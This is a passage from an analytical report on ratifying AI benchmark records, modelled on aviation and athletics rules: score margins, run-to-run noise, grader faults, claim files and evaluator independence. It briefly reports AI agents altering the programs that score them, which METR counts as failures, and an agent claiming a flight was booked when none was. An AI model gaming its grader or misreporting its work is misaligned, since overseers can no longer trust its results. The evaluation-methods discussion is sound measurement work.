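Some systems do all their training inside the attempt, so a body could verify their total training compute. Vakde trained a small model from scratch on the puzzles, with the test answers hidden, so the 67 cents includes the training. CompressARC, another system that Chollet and colleagues describe, starts with a random network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, trains for about 20 minutes on one gaming graphics card, and scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1. An official with the code and a similar card could repeat the whole process, so "no training before the attempt" is a practical class, even though a general limit on training compute is impractical.

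## Measurement error and the margin a new record must clear

Suppose a system scores 61% in a category where the record is 60%, within the same compute limit. The new system may be slightly better, or it may only have had a lucky run. The FAI deals with such cases by requiring a new result to exceed the standing record by a set margin to replace it.

### Margins and precision in aviation

The FAI's specialist commissions, which set the margin a new record must clear, cannot certify a performance more precisely than the measuring equipment allows. If an altimeter is accurate only to 50 metres, the record list can't give the altitude to the nearest metre.

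For aeroplanes, the FAI sets these margins and accuracy requirements.

| Record | Margin | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 3% or 300 m, whichever is less | ±1% |
| Distance | 1% or 100 km, whichever is less | ±0.02% |
| Greatest payload | 1% or 500 kg, whichever is less | ±1% |
| Speed | 1% | Distance ±0.02%, time ±0.1% |
| Time to climb | 3% | Height ±1%, time ±0.1% |
| Fuel efficiency | 3% | Distance ±0.02%, mass ±1% |

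The speed margin is much larger than the instrument error. Errors in distance and time could make a measured speed wrong by about 0.12%, so a comparison of two pilots' speeds could be off by 0.24%, a quarter of the margin. The rest of the margin presumably allows for weather and stops pilots from claiming a new record for every tiny improvement.

The altitude margin works less well at great heights. It is 3% or 300 metres, whichever is smaller, so a pilot has to beat Massimo Ralli's 17,315 metres by 300 metres rather than 519. But if the two altitudes were wrong by 1% in opposite directions, the errors could add up to about 350 metres, and a pilot who flew slightly lower than Ralli could take the record. The payload margin has the same weakness, since it is no larger than the permitted error of a single weighing. An AI record body should measure the error first and then base the margin on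 it.

### Athletics and the wind

Athletics sets no margin for new records. Under the rules that World Athletics, the sport's world federation, brought into force in November 2023, an athlete who equals a record gets the same status as the existing holder. The federation instead limits the tailwind, which affects performance. In outdoor races up to 200 metres, and in the long jump and triple jump, officials measure the wind at every attempt, and the federation does not ratify a result if the tailwind averages more than 2.0 metres per second.

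The claim has to include the reading, so a missing measurement counts against the athlete. (A disputed reading kept the Cuban Iván Pedroso's 1995 long jump off the record list.)

Wind conditions still vary within the limit. A sprinter with a tailwind of 1.9 metres per second gets more help than one running in still air, but both times count equally for records. World Athletics corrects wind-assisted results for its world rankings instead of excluding them. It could do the same for records, but they would then depend partly on the correction formula, which people would dispute.

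### The standard error of an AI score

A benchmark score can misstate an AI system's ability for two reasons. The benchmark contains only some of the tasks its makers could have written, and a different selection might have suited the system better. The system can also get different results on the same tasks from one run to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

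When a system tries each task once, one formula covers both. If the system solves a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% on 120 tasks, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/120), or about 4.5 percentage points.

The difference between two independent scores has a larger error than either score alone, because both scores can be wrong. If each has a standard error of 4.5 points, the difference has a standard error of 4.5 × √2, or about 6.3 points. People usually ask for a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good. That requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points. If one system scored 60% on 120 tasks and another scored 70% on a different 120, the evaluator could not be confident that the second was better.

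The FAI's precision rule would change how developers report their scores. Anthropic reported Claude Mythos 5.1's score on the 49 questions of ArXivMath as 91.33%. The standard error could be as much as 4 points, so even "91%" would overstate the score's precision.

### How much runs vary

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs. It tested every combination of three open models, two harnesses and two settings for the randomness of the model's output, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

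Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because small rounding differences on the servers can still change a word. In one case, two runs of the same model produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

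Small differences between runs have more time to grow on longer tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, one agent attempted the same task three times. It scored zero in one run and completed a stage before stalling in another.

For a coding benchmark, the margin should cover the choice of tasks as well as this variation, because people use the score to judge how well a system writes code, and hardly anyone cares about the particular 500 tasks. One could argue that only this variation should matter, since the record is for these particular tasks and the FAI doesn't ask whether an aeroplane would also have been faster over a different course. Wang accepts this reasoning for a driving test with published questions, and for important open problems, where a single success is enough.

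### Comparing systems on the same tasks

If two systems attempt the same tasks, a hard set lowers both scores, so much of the error in the difference between them cancels out. Suppose the record holder solved 72 of 120 tasks and a challenger solves 80, a lead of 6.7 points. If the two had attempted independent sets of tasks, that lead would fall far short of the 12 points needed. But suppose they attempted the same 120 tasks, and both solved 70 and both failed 38. Their results then differ on only 12 tasks, of which the challenger alone solved ten and the record holder alone solved two.

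The 108 tasks on which they agree don't help determine which is better. The standard error of the difference is now √(12 − 8²/120)/120, or about 2.8 points, so the challenger needs a lead of 5.5 points and has one of 6.7. If the two had differed on 30 tasks, 19 to 11, the lead would be the same, but the challenger would have needed almost 9 points.

Wang calculated the margin needed on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, for models scoring around 50%. The margin is 11 points when the models' scores are compared separately and 8 when they are compared problem by problem. Averaging many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

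This method requires the result on every task for both systems, not just the totals. A claim file should therefore include task-by-task results, or the next claimant will have to clear a wider margin than necessary. The body can keep these results itself if the test set is private.

### The best of several runs

A claimant who makes ten runs and reports the best one will overstate the system's ability, even if every run was honest. If the runs' scores are normally distributed, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten averages about 3 points too high.

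In a study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent averaged 23.9% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Its best run should have been around 26.1%, and was actually 26.4%. A developer that published only that run would appear to have improved the agent by 2.5 points, even though nothing had changed.

Selection can inflate a score even when the claimant does not intend it. ARC Prize's six Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6 Astra, one for each effort level, averaged 98.3%, but people quote the highest, 99.9%. If effort made no difference and the scores varied only by luck, the best of the six would still be about 1.3 points above the average. It was 1.6 points above, so luck may explain most of the gap.

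A record list is biased upward because it keeps only the highest result. If ten equally good systems each make one honest run, the record will be about as inflated as one system's best of ten runs.

### ARC Prize's single run

ARC Prize's policy of reporting a single run prevents anyone from picking the best of several runs at the same setting, sends the semi-private tasks to outside servers less often, and lets a small nonprofit afford to test more models. Nine runs of Astra would have cost at least $156,000.

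With only one run, a reader can't tell how much a score would change if ARC Prize repeated the test. The formula for the standard error of a proportion gives an upper limit, because ARC-AGI-3 games can earn partial scores. For Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness, that limit is about 6.5 points if the set still has 55 games. Astra's 54.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck, so one run was enough to establish it. But Astra scored 59.3% at the next effort level down, and one run at each level can't establish which is better.

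Small samples also cause problems in ARC Prize's check on systems from outside teams. ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are close, which on ARC-AGI-2 means within 3 points. If each set has 120 tasks, the two scores of a system that solves 60% of such tasks would differ by more than 3 points nearly two times out of three by chance. Matching the sets for difficulty would reduce this gap somewhat, but the limit still looks too tight. The limits of 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 points for ARC-AGI-3 are more realistic.

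Other benchmarks do repeat their runs. Scores on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents in a command-line terminal, are generally averages over several repetitions, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* shows the leader at 84.7%, plus or minus 2.1 points, and the runner-up at 84.5%, plus or minus 2.6. These intervals don't support Snorkel AI's claim that the rank order is real. The leader isn't clearly ahead of the entries in second through fifth place.

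Even those intervals are probably too narrow. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for counting only run-to-run variation. With fewer than 100 tasks, a score of 84.7% from one run would be uncertain by at least 7 points either way if the choice of tasks were also counted. Repeating the same tasks removes only part of that uncertainty.

A sensible compromise would be to run every system once and repeat the test only when the result is close to the record. The body should then average only the repeat runs. It ordered them because the first score was high, so including that score would bring some of its luck into the average.

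### Servers, time limits and graders

Repeating a test doesn't help if every run has the same fault. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources available to the agent. Under the strictest setting, the server shut down any task that went over its recommended memory, even for a moment, while the loosest setting had no limit.

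| Resources | Tasks lost to infrastructure faults | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Raising it further let the agent use methods that would otherwise have been impossible. On one statistics task, some models installed a large set of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed very little memory. As the limit loosens, the advantage therefore shifts from models that use few resources to models that make good use of plentiful ones.

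The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it did not measure this. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the test conditions match.

A record body could treat memory above the recommended amount like a tailwind. It would set a maximum for memory, processors and time, require a reading from every run, and refuse to ratify any claim whose run exceeded a maximum or had no reading. Terminal-Bench already uses Anthropic's method to choose such limits. For version 4.0, its developers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then picked a level that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach.

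Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from the test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full 500. When ratifying a record, the body should count missing tasks as failures, which also gives claimants an incentive to fix infrastructure problems.

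The grader, the program or model that marks the work, can be wrong too. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when the database may contain no reservation. A grader that checks only the agent's last message would pass it. Tasks can also have faults that make a correct answer fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. If correct answers failed on all of those tasks, no system could score much above 70% without cheating.

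Repairs to benchmark tasks can change scores noticeably. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports changes to 28 tasks in version 2.1, after which agents solved several tasks that none had solved before. The FAI allows a commission to approve a scoring program instead of writing out the calculations, but the commission must then test the program and track its versions. AI evaluators should likewise test their graders and track the versions.

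### A margin rule

Under the FAI's margins, a pilot knows before take-off what mark to beat. An AI record body can also set its margins in advance. Wang found that, across many benchmarks, when two models attempt the same tasks once each, the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as the standard error of a single score. The body can therefore calculate a margin from the standing record and the number of tasks. For a record of 60%, the margins would be as follows.

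| Tasks | Standard error | Margin on the same tasks | Margin on different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 6.6 points | 12.9 points | 18.3 points |
| 120 | 4.5 points | 8.8 points | 12.4 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |

A claimant who wants a smaller margin can make more runs. The claimant would declare the number of runs in advance, and the body would average them all and recalculate the margin from the task-by-task results. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified typically takes nine runs of each system, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those figures account only for run-to-run variation, so if the two systems ran with different server settings, the margin for an agent test should still be at least Anthropic's 3 points.

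These margins would stop many real improvements from becoming records. A system whose true lead exactly equals the margin would clear it only about half the time. If three developers each improved on the last by 3 points, only the third might get a record. That seems acceptable, because the log and the rankings would still include every score.

A system can also clear the margin by chance. If 40 systems no better than the record holder made claims, about one would do so. On a popular benchmark, the body could multiply the standard error by 2.58 instead of 1.96, which would lower the rate to about one in 200.

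### When scores approach 100%

When a record is close to 100%, even a perfect score may not clear the required margin. Suppose the record holder failed five tasks and a challenger solves every task. If the two systems were equally good, each of those five tasks would be equally likely to favour either system, and the chance that all five would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. That is too high to meet the 95% level. If the record holder had failed six tasks, the chance would be about 3%, and a perfect score would be enough.

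On benchmarks that mark each task as passed or failed, the body should stop naming new record holders on the basis of one run once the current holder fails only five tasks in a single run. That is a score of about 96% on a benchmark with 120 tasks and 99% on one with 500. Later systems that match the holder's score could share the record, as athletes do.

Developers could then compete on cost or reliability. A reliability record would count only the tasks that a system solves in all five runs. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 63.5% of tasks on average but only 49.1% in all five runs. Requiring five successes widens small differences between systems near the top of the scale. A system with a 98% chance of solving each task would solve about 90% of them in all five runs, and one with a 99.5% chance would solve about 98%.

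The stretching works only if the system itself caused the remaining failures. Before opening a reliability list, the body should have people check the last few failed tasks, since a task that every strong system fails may have a broken grader.

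## From claim to ratified record

A score that clears the margin is still a claim. Someone has to check that the run took place as described, and until then people need a name for the result.

### An FAI claim from flight to final record

Every record attempt under the FAI's 2026 code needs an official observer. Observers register with a national air sport organisation, must know the rules for the record, and must "be independent and not be perceived to have a conflict of interests". They can watch in person or work remotely from video, satellite positions and other sensor data, if they can vouch for the data. If something happens where no observer can see it, two independent witnesses can certify it, but an observer must verify and countersign their statements.

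The pilot, the observer or an organisation involved sends the FAI a preliminary notice within seven days of the attempt. The FAI posts the details on its website and emails them to national organisations and its own commissions. Everyone in the sport can then see that the FAI has received a claim but not yet accepted it.

The pilot's national organisation first certifies the full file, which must reach the FAI within 120 days of the attempt. The file contains the observers' certificates, the identity of the aircraft and engine, the pilot's licence details and a statement that the attempt followed the code. The FAI's secretariat and the relevant commission check the file, can ask for more evidence, and must explain any refusal in writing. If they accept the claim, the FAI announces the record, and the certification becomes final 90 days later unless someone appeals.

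| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent observer | Invented or misdescribed flights | Faults hidden inside the aircraft |
| Public notice within 7 days | Problems that rivals or bystanders know about | Earlier failed attempts |
| Full file within 120 days | Missing measurements and certificates | False documents that look complete |
| Check by secretariat and commission | Broken rules that show up in the file | Anything the file leaves out |
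| 90 days before the record is final | Late evidence | Evidence that takes years to appear |

The national organisation is a weak point because it certifies the file of a pilot whose success reflects well on it. The FAI later does its own check, but relies mostly on that file.

Pilots also notify the FAI after the flight, so they need not mention earlier failed attempts. That does no harm in aviation, because those failures don't change the altitude a pilot later reaches. But the best of ten runs overstates an AI system's ability, so an AI record body should require notice before the run.

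World Athletics' *Competition Rules* (2023) accept a record only if, before the day of the competition, the national federation authorised it and the organisers advertised it. At least three athletes must take part in an individual event. A runner who drops out of a 10-kilometre race can't claim a record for the first 5 kilometres. AI claimants should also have to finish all the tasks, or they could stop after 200 of 500 when their score happened to be high.

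### Evidence that officials must collect at once

An athlete who breaks or equals a world record must give a doping sample straight after the event. World Athletics refuses to ratify the record if nobody takes a sample, if the testers break the rules, or if the laboratory can't analyse the sample. UK Athletics' *Anti-Doping Requirements for Record Breaking Performances* tells athletes at a meeting without testers to ask the organiser for help, because they lose the record if they miss the immediate test.

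Officials take the athlete's shoe as well. World Athletics' *Athletic Shoe Regulations* (2021), since replaced, allowed an independent expert to cut the shoe open. Athletes had to keep their shoes with them until officials took them, and could not hand them to a coach or throw them into the crowd. World Athletics' *Shoe Control Guidelines* add a receipt, a secure bag and a chain-of-custody form. Officials need only one shoe if both are the same model.

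The national federation of the host country sends the application form within 30 days, with the full results, the programme and, for automatically timed track events, the photo-finish images. World Athletics' *Technical information related to the organisation of competitions* lists separate forms for track, field, road running, race walking and combined events. An AI body would also need different forms for a multiple-choice test and a week-long agent task. World Athletics' president and chief executive ratify records together and refer doubtful cases to its Council.

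Some evidence about an AI run is as short-lived as a doping sample. The developer may update the model, withdraw it or, as with the o3 preview, never release it. A hosting company may also delete its logs.

An observer should save the logs, the harness code and the model's exact version name as soon as the run ends. The observer can then publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files. If anyone later edits the files, their hash will no longer match the published one. The observer should calculate the hash instead of the claimant, because a hash can't prove that the logs were genuine to begin with. The developer should also keep a frozen copy of the model until the record is final.

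An AI body could treat unreleased models much as World Athletics treated prototype shoes in its 2022 rules. A new shoe had to be available for athletes to buy a month before anyone first competed in it. The rules made an exception for "development shoes", prototypes that an athlete could wear for up to 12 months with written approval, though not at the Olympics or the federation's own championships. The AI body could accept a claim about an unreleased model, label the model as unreleased, and set a date by which outsiders must be able to test it. If the developer misses the date, the result would stay in the log but not on the record list.

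### How long ratification takes

The Kenyan runner Kelvin Kiptum ran a marathon in 2:00:35 in Chicago on 8 October 2023. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2024) announced 121 days later, on 6 February, that the time was officially a record. The Star's *What it means to ratify a record in athletics* (2024) notes that Eliud Kipchoge's previous record had also taken almost four months to ratify.

More recent waits vary a lot, according to Carveth (2026), in *Jacob Kiplimo's Half-Marathon World Record Ratified*.

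| Record | Date | Days until ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Wanyonyi, 1,000 m | 10 July 2026 | 55 |
| Ja'Kobe Tharp, 110 m hurdles | 10 June 2026 | 85 |
| Sabastian Sawe, marathon | 26 April 2026 | 88 |
| Mondo Duplantis, pole vault | 12 March 2026 | 133 |
| Jacob Kiplimo, half-marathon | 8 March 2026 | 179 |

World Athletics gave no reason for Kiplimo's long wait. Yomif Kejelcha ran 56:51 eleven days before World Athletics ratified Kiplimo's 57:20, so Kiplimo's time was no longer the fastest when it became the official record.

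Slow checking has benefits, though. Kiplimo had run even faster, 56:42, in Barcelona in February 2025. Carveth reports that broadcast pictures showed Kiplimo 10 to 15 metres behind the lead car for long stretches, which broke the rule against pacing help. World Athletics took almost a year to reject the time. If it had listed 56:42 immediately, it would have had to remove the time later, and other runners would have spent that year chasing a time that didn't count.

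(Carveth also mentions a wait of more than 15 months for Kejelcha's 10-kilometre record. This was probably not slow paperwork. World Athletics (2026) explains that the ratification followed the disqualification of Rhonex Kipruto, whose time from 2020 was seven seconds faster.)

These delays would be too long for an AI body. An FAI claim that uses every day allowed takes 210 days to become final, not counting the FAI's own checks. That is more than half of a benchmark's useful life if it lasts a year. But much of the wait in sport comes from physical work such as laboratory analysis and remeasuring a road, whereas the logs of an AI run exist as soon as it ends. An AI body could reasonably ask for the file within two weeks, decide within 30 days, and allow another 30 for objections.

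New claims would arrive while older ones were pending. Suppose the record on a 120-task benchmark is 60%, one developer has a pending claim of 70%, and another submits 75%. If a new record must beat the old one by about 8 points, the 75% is a record only if the body refuses the 70%. The body should decide claims in order of run date and tell each new claimant about any pending claims.

### An AI claim at ARC Prize

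ARC Prize has two routes to its Verified Leaderboard, and they involve different checks.

Large developers take the shorter route. ARC Prize chooses which of their models to test, writes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, and runs the model on the semi-private tasks itself. For ARC-AGI-3 it then publishes replays of the games. If the model is already public, ARC Prize publishes the results within 30 days of finishing the test. If it isn't, the 30 days start when the developer releases it.

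Because ARC Prize does the testing, a developer can't misreport the score, run the test ten times and keep the best result, or add an undeclared tool on ARC Prize's side. But ARC Prize can't see what happens on the developer's servers, so it has to trust that the model it tests is the one customers get and that the developer deletes the tasks afterwards as agreed.

The publication rule also doesn't oblige ARC Prize to publish a result if a developer has a model tested before release, dislikes the result and never releases the model. ARC Prize discourages developers from using its tests for repeated tuning, which limits the problem. A public notice that a test had taken place, without the score, would solve most of the problem.

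Outside teams take a longer route, starting on the Community Leaderboard, where ARC Prize reviews each entry only lightly. ARC Prize's board picks exceptional entries for verification and consults the academic panel when it wants a second opinion. The team then supplies a Kaggle notebook that runs with one click. ARC Prize audits the code, replaces the public tasks with semi-private ones, and runs the notebook, using its own accounts for any outside computing services.

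The code audit can catch stored answers, a program that copies the tasks to an unknown server, or a manual step that the team didn't mention. It can't show what a model learned in training, because nobody can read that from the weights the way they can read a program. Running the system on withheld tasks partly addresses this by exposing memorised public answers.

ARC Prize then applies its limits on the gap between the public and semi-private scores.

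| Benchmark | Set on which ARC Prize expects higher scores | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

These agreement bands work best on high scores. A system that scores 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 must score at least 85% on the semi-private ones, which would stop most harnesses that depend on knowledge of the public games. The bands exclude very little at low scores. A system that scored 14% by memorising a few public games would pass even if it solved none of the semi-private ones.

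The bands also apply equally whichever score is higher. If the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 are easier, a system that wasn't tuned to the public games should do better on the semi-private ones. A public score 15 points above the semi-private one would then be a strong sign of tuning, but the rule allows it. ARC Prize could measure the usual gap between the two scores for untuned models and set the band around that gap.

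The bands also can't detect a leak that affects both sets, because the two scores of a model that has seen the semi-private tasks too may match exactly. ARC Prize therefore tracks the gap between the scores over time and treats a narrowing gap as a warning that the semi-private set may have leaked. That makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where public scores start out higher. But on ARC-AGI-3, a leak would widen the gap, going by ARC Prize's own account of the difficulty.

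### How METR, Epoch AI and MLCommons check results

METR runs its own tests, and its staff read agents' attempts for signs of cheating, such as an agent altering the program that scores it. METR has counted successes gained by cheating as failures, which a purely automatic grader could not have done. This review works less well when a developer hides the model's reasoning, because staff can see less of what the agent did.

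Epoch AI also runs many of its own tests and publishes the logs, so readers can look up individual answers. These tests are useful because a released model can differ from the one a company announced. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The version released the following April was weaker, but it was the only one customers could get, and it scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Neither score was necessarily wrong, because the models were different and OpenAI had probably used more compute and a different harness.

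MLCommons relies on competing companies to check each other's MLPerf results. The companies submit their results by a common deadline and keep them confidential until publication. During the review period, they can inspect each other's code and logs and file objections, which a review committee settles. A company may then have to correct a result, withdraw it or move it to the division with looser rules. For some tests, MLCommons also sends an auditor to inspect a few of the systems.

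Competitors make good reviewers because they understand the tricks and benefit from exposing them. But they are less likely to object to a loophole they all use. The common deadline also helps because every company has its own results at stake and nobody can study a rival's entry before submitting. AI developers release models on different days, so a record body would need another way to get rivals to take part. It could let them read each claim file, with the private test items removed, for two weeks.

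A company that advertises an MLPerf score without going through the review has to label the score as not verified by MLCommons.

### Results that nobody has ratified yet

Most AI announcements carry no such label. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Both systems solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold.

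OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs and announced the result on 19 July. Google DeepMind had the contest's official coordinators grade its answers and announced its result two days later. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' marking guidelines, which were not public. One lost point would have meant a silver medal instead of gold.

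OpenAI published its proofs, so mathematicians could judge them for themselves. Coordinators officially graded Google DeepMind's proofs, but the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers could not check how much compute the companies had used or whether people had helped. No observer had watched the systems produce the proofs, as an FAI observer would watch a flight.

The timing also caused an argument. Some organisers wanted companies to wait a week so that the students could have the attention. OpenAI said the one organiser it had contacted asked it only to wait until after the closing ceremony. A public notice system would have let OpenAI register its claim on the day without announcing a gold medal, and shown readers which checks each company had completed.

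Figures can also change after an announcement. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five metrics in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The edit that TNW described more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench. Anyone who compared the two models using the original post would have overestimated Astra's lead.

Late changes like this are normal. Companies finish evaluations close to the launch date, graders turn out to be faulty, and someone notices that an older model ran at the wrong setting. Treating every correction as a scandal would give developers a reason to leave errors in place. Readers need a dated list of corrections, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6. The FAI's code of rules similarly opens with a list of amendments, and it marks each altered passage with a double line in the margin.

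The body should lock the figure in a record claim when it receives the file. The claimant could correct the figure later, but any correction would be public, and one that affected the margin would restart the objection period.

One weakness of provisional labels is that people drop them. World Athletics' rules state that no performance is a world record until the federation ratifies it. On the day of Sawe's marathon, World Athletics' *Sawe breaks two-hour barrier with 1:59:30 world record at London Marathon* (2026) put an asterisk after "world record" in its text but not in its headline. AIMS's *Yomif Kejelcha runs 56:51 to regain title* (2026), from the association of road-race organisers, put asterisks on both Kejelcha's time and Kiplimo's, and explained that Kiplimo's was still awaiting ratification. A word would survive copying better than a symbol, so an AI body should call such results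 "pending claims" and not use the word "record" until it has ratified them.

### Who may ratify

A record body needs money and access to models, and the companies it tests have plenty of both. When ARC Prize launched its verification programme, it announced donations from five AI labs to develop ARC-AGI-3. It said the money would pay for more games, software and access for researchers, and would not affect testing or scores.

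Under its policy, ARC Prize names its donors, gives them no special access to withheld tasks, and refuses to edit or delay results at their request. It has also published some embarrassing scores, including 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that is better evidence of independence than a promise. Influence over the conditions of a test would be harder to notice than a changed score. Nothing suggests that donations affected ARC Prize's decision to publish Astra's runs above its spending cap, but a body that takes money from developers should explain such an exception in writing.

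A ratifying body can charge claimants and still be impartial. The FAI charges an administration fee for certifying each record. A fixed fee is safer than a donation because a claimant can't increase it as a reward or withdraw it after a bad result. It would be safest if claimants paid in advance and got no refund, whatever the decision. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, also allows customers to pay, but requires the laboratory to identify and deal with risks to its impartiality.

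METR has gone further and declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. Companies can still have influence without paying. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared confidential information. A record body can let a company remove trade secrets, but the company should have no say over the score or the decision.

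ARC Prize requires board members and staff to disclose shares, advisory roles and past or expected jobs at any lab whose models it tests. They must stay out of decisions about that lab. As written, the rule would still allow someone with shares in one developer to decide on a claim by its main competitor. Since a new record takes the title from the current holder, people with ties to that holder or to anyone with a pending claim should also be recused.

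The academic panel provides some outside oversight, though less than ARC Prize suggested at launch. ARC Prize initially named four members, said they would audit its methods, and expected to add more. The current policy lists three members and describes a high-level review. That may be enough for an ordinary leaderboard, but before a record is ratified, at least one person who had no part in the test should read the whole file and sign it.

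A company that funds a benchmark may also get access to its withheld tasks. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was holding back another set to check for overfitting. Even if OpenAI kept to the agreement, its competitors had no such access, so a record on those problems would not have been a fair comparison. A body should ratify results only on tasks that no claimant has seen, and it should say who paid for them.

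Strict rules can also shut out small developers. ARC Prize tests commercial models only if the company's service brings in more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with that many paying customers needs a model that works generally, so it has less incentive to build one that is good only at the benchmark. This is plausible, but revenue is an indirect test. Large companies also advertise their ARC-AGI scores, and a small company may have an excellent general model but few customers.

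A small team can get around the revenue test by publishing its complete solution as open source, and ARC Prize will then reimburse up to $2,500 of the cost of a verified high score. A start-up that wants to keep its model private can't use either route. The stronger reason for excluding it is probably security, because ARC Prize would have to send the semi-private tasks to a company it has no reason to trust. If so, it would be better for the start-up to install its model on an offline machine controlled by the record body, which could delete the model afterwards. The body would then have no need for a revenue test.

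For world and European records, UK Athletics says that the event organiser or the athlete's national federation should pay for the doping test. World Para Athletics, which has separate regulations, accepts a record even if the athlete who set it was not tested, provided that random testing took place at the competition. An AI body could limit its costs in a similar way, by auditing claims at random in minor categories and checking every claim only in the main ones.

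Standards for third-party AI evaluators are new. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, has published AEF-1, which sets minimum levels of independence, access and transparency. AEF-1 is a good basis for deciding who may run a test, but ratification also needs someone to vouch for the evaluator. World Athletics sends doping samples only to laboratories that the World Anti-Doping Agency has accredited. AI evaluation has no established accreditor, so for now a record body would have to publish its own list of approved evaluators and its reasons for choosing them.

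### A claim file for GPT-6 Astra

The file below is for Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the score in the September headlines. The middle column comes from what ARC Prize and OpenAI have published, and the last column lists what a ratifying body should ask for.

| Item | Entry | What the body still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 99.9%, semi-private games, September 2026 | Score for each game; date of the run |
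| Category | Open, Provider Adapter | An opening standard, since the list has no earlier record |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Exact version; promise to keep a frozen copy |
| Harness | Provider Adapter, with retained reasoning and compaction | Code version; name of the model that writes the summaries |
| Memory | Keeps private reasoning between turns | Confirmation that memory was empty before each game |
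| Tools | Only the game's own actions, under ARC Prize's default policy | Configuration file |
| Human help | None reported | Signed statement from OpenAI and ARC Prize |
| Compute | $18,817 at retail prices | Token counts; explanation for exceeding the $10,000 cap |
| Runs | One at each of six effort levels, scoring 96.7% to 99.9% | Any other runs, including failed ones |
| Exposure to tasks | Semi-private tasks sent to OpenAI under a no-retention agreement | List of earlier tests that sent OpenAI the same games |
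| Observer | ARC Prize ran the test | Signature of someone outside the test team |
| Evidence | Replays of the games | Private reasoning, or a note that officials could not read it |
| Interests | AI labs donate to ARC Prize | Donations from OpenAI and its competitors; recusals |

On this evidence, a body could immediately list the result as a pending claim. It could not ratify the result in a $10,000 class, because the run cost almost twice that. The cost would not matter in the open category, where the main obstacle would be the missing outside signature.

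Astra's 99.9% is the highest of six scores that may differ mostly by luck, so the body should also consider which score to print. If OpenAI had named the high effort level before the test, the body could print 99.9% without reservation. Otherwise it should repeat the run at that level and ratify the new score, even if it is 98%.

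## How to settle contested claims

People dispute records for four main reasons. Evidence may be missing, someone may have broken a rule, the entrant may not be the system named on the claim, or a result may be correct but of uncertain origin. Each needs different evidence and a different remedy, so a record body should work out which kind of dispute it faces before investigating.

| Dispute | Evidence that would settle it | Usual remedy |
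|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The original reading or log, or a repeat run | Refuse the claim without blaming anyone |
| Broken rule | Transcripts of the run, grader code | Re-score or void; ban only for deliberate cheating |
| Identity of the entrant | Exact version name, frozen copy of the model | List the result under the right name |
| Origin of a correct result | Dated drafts, prompts, training data | Keep the result; correct its category or credit |

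### Missing evidence

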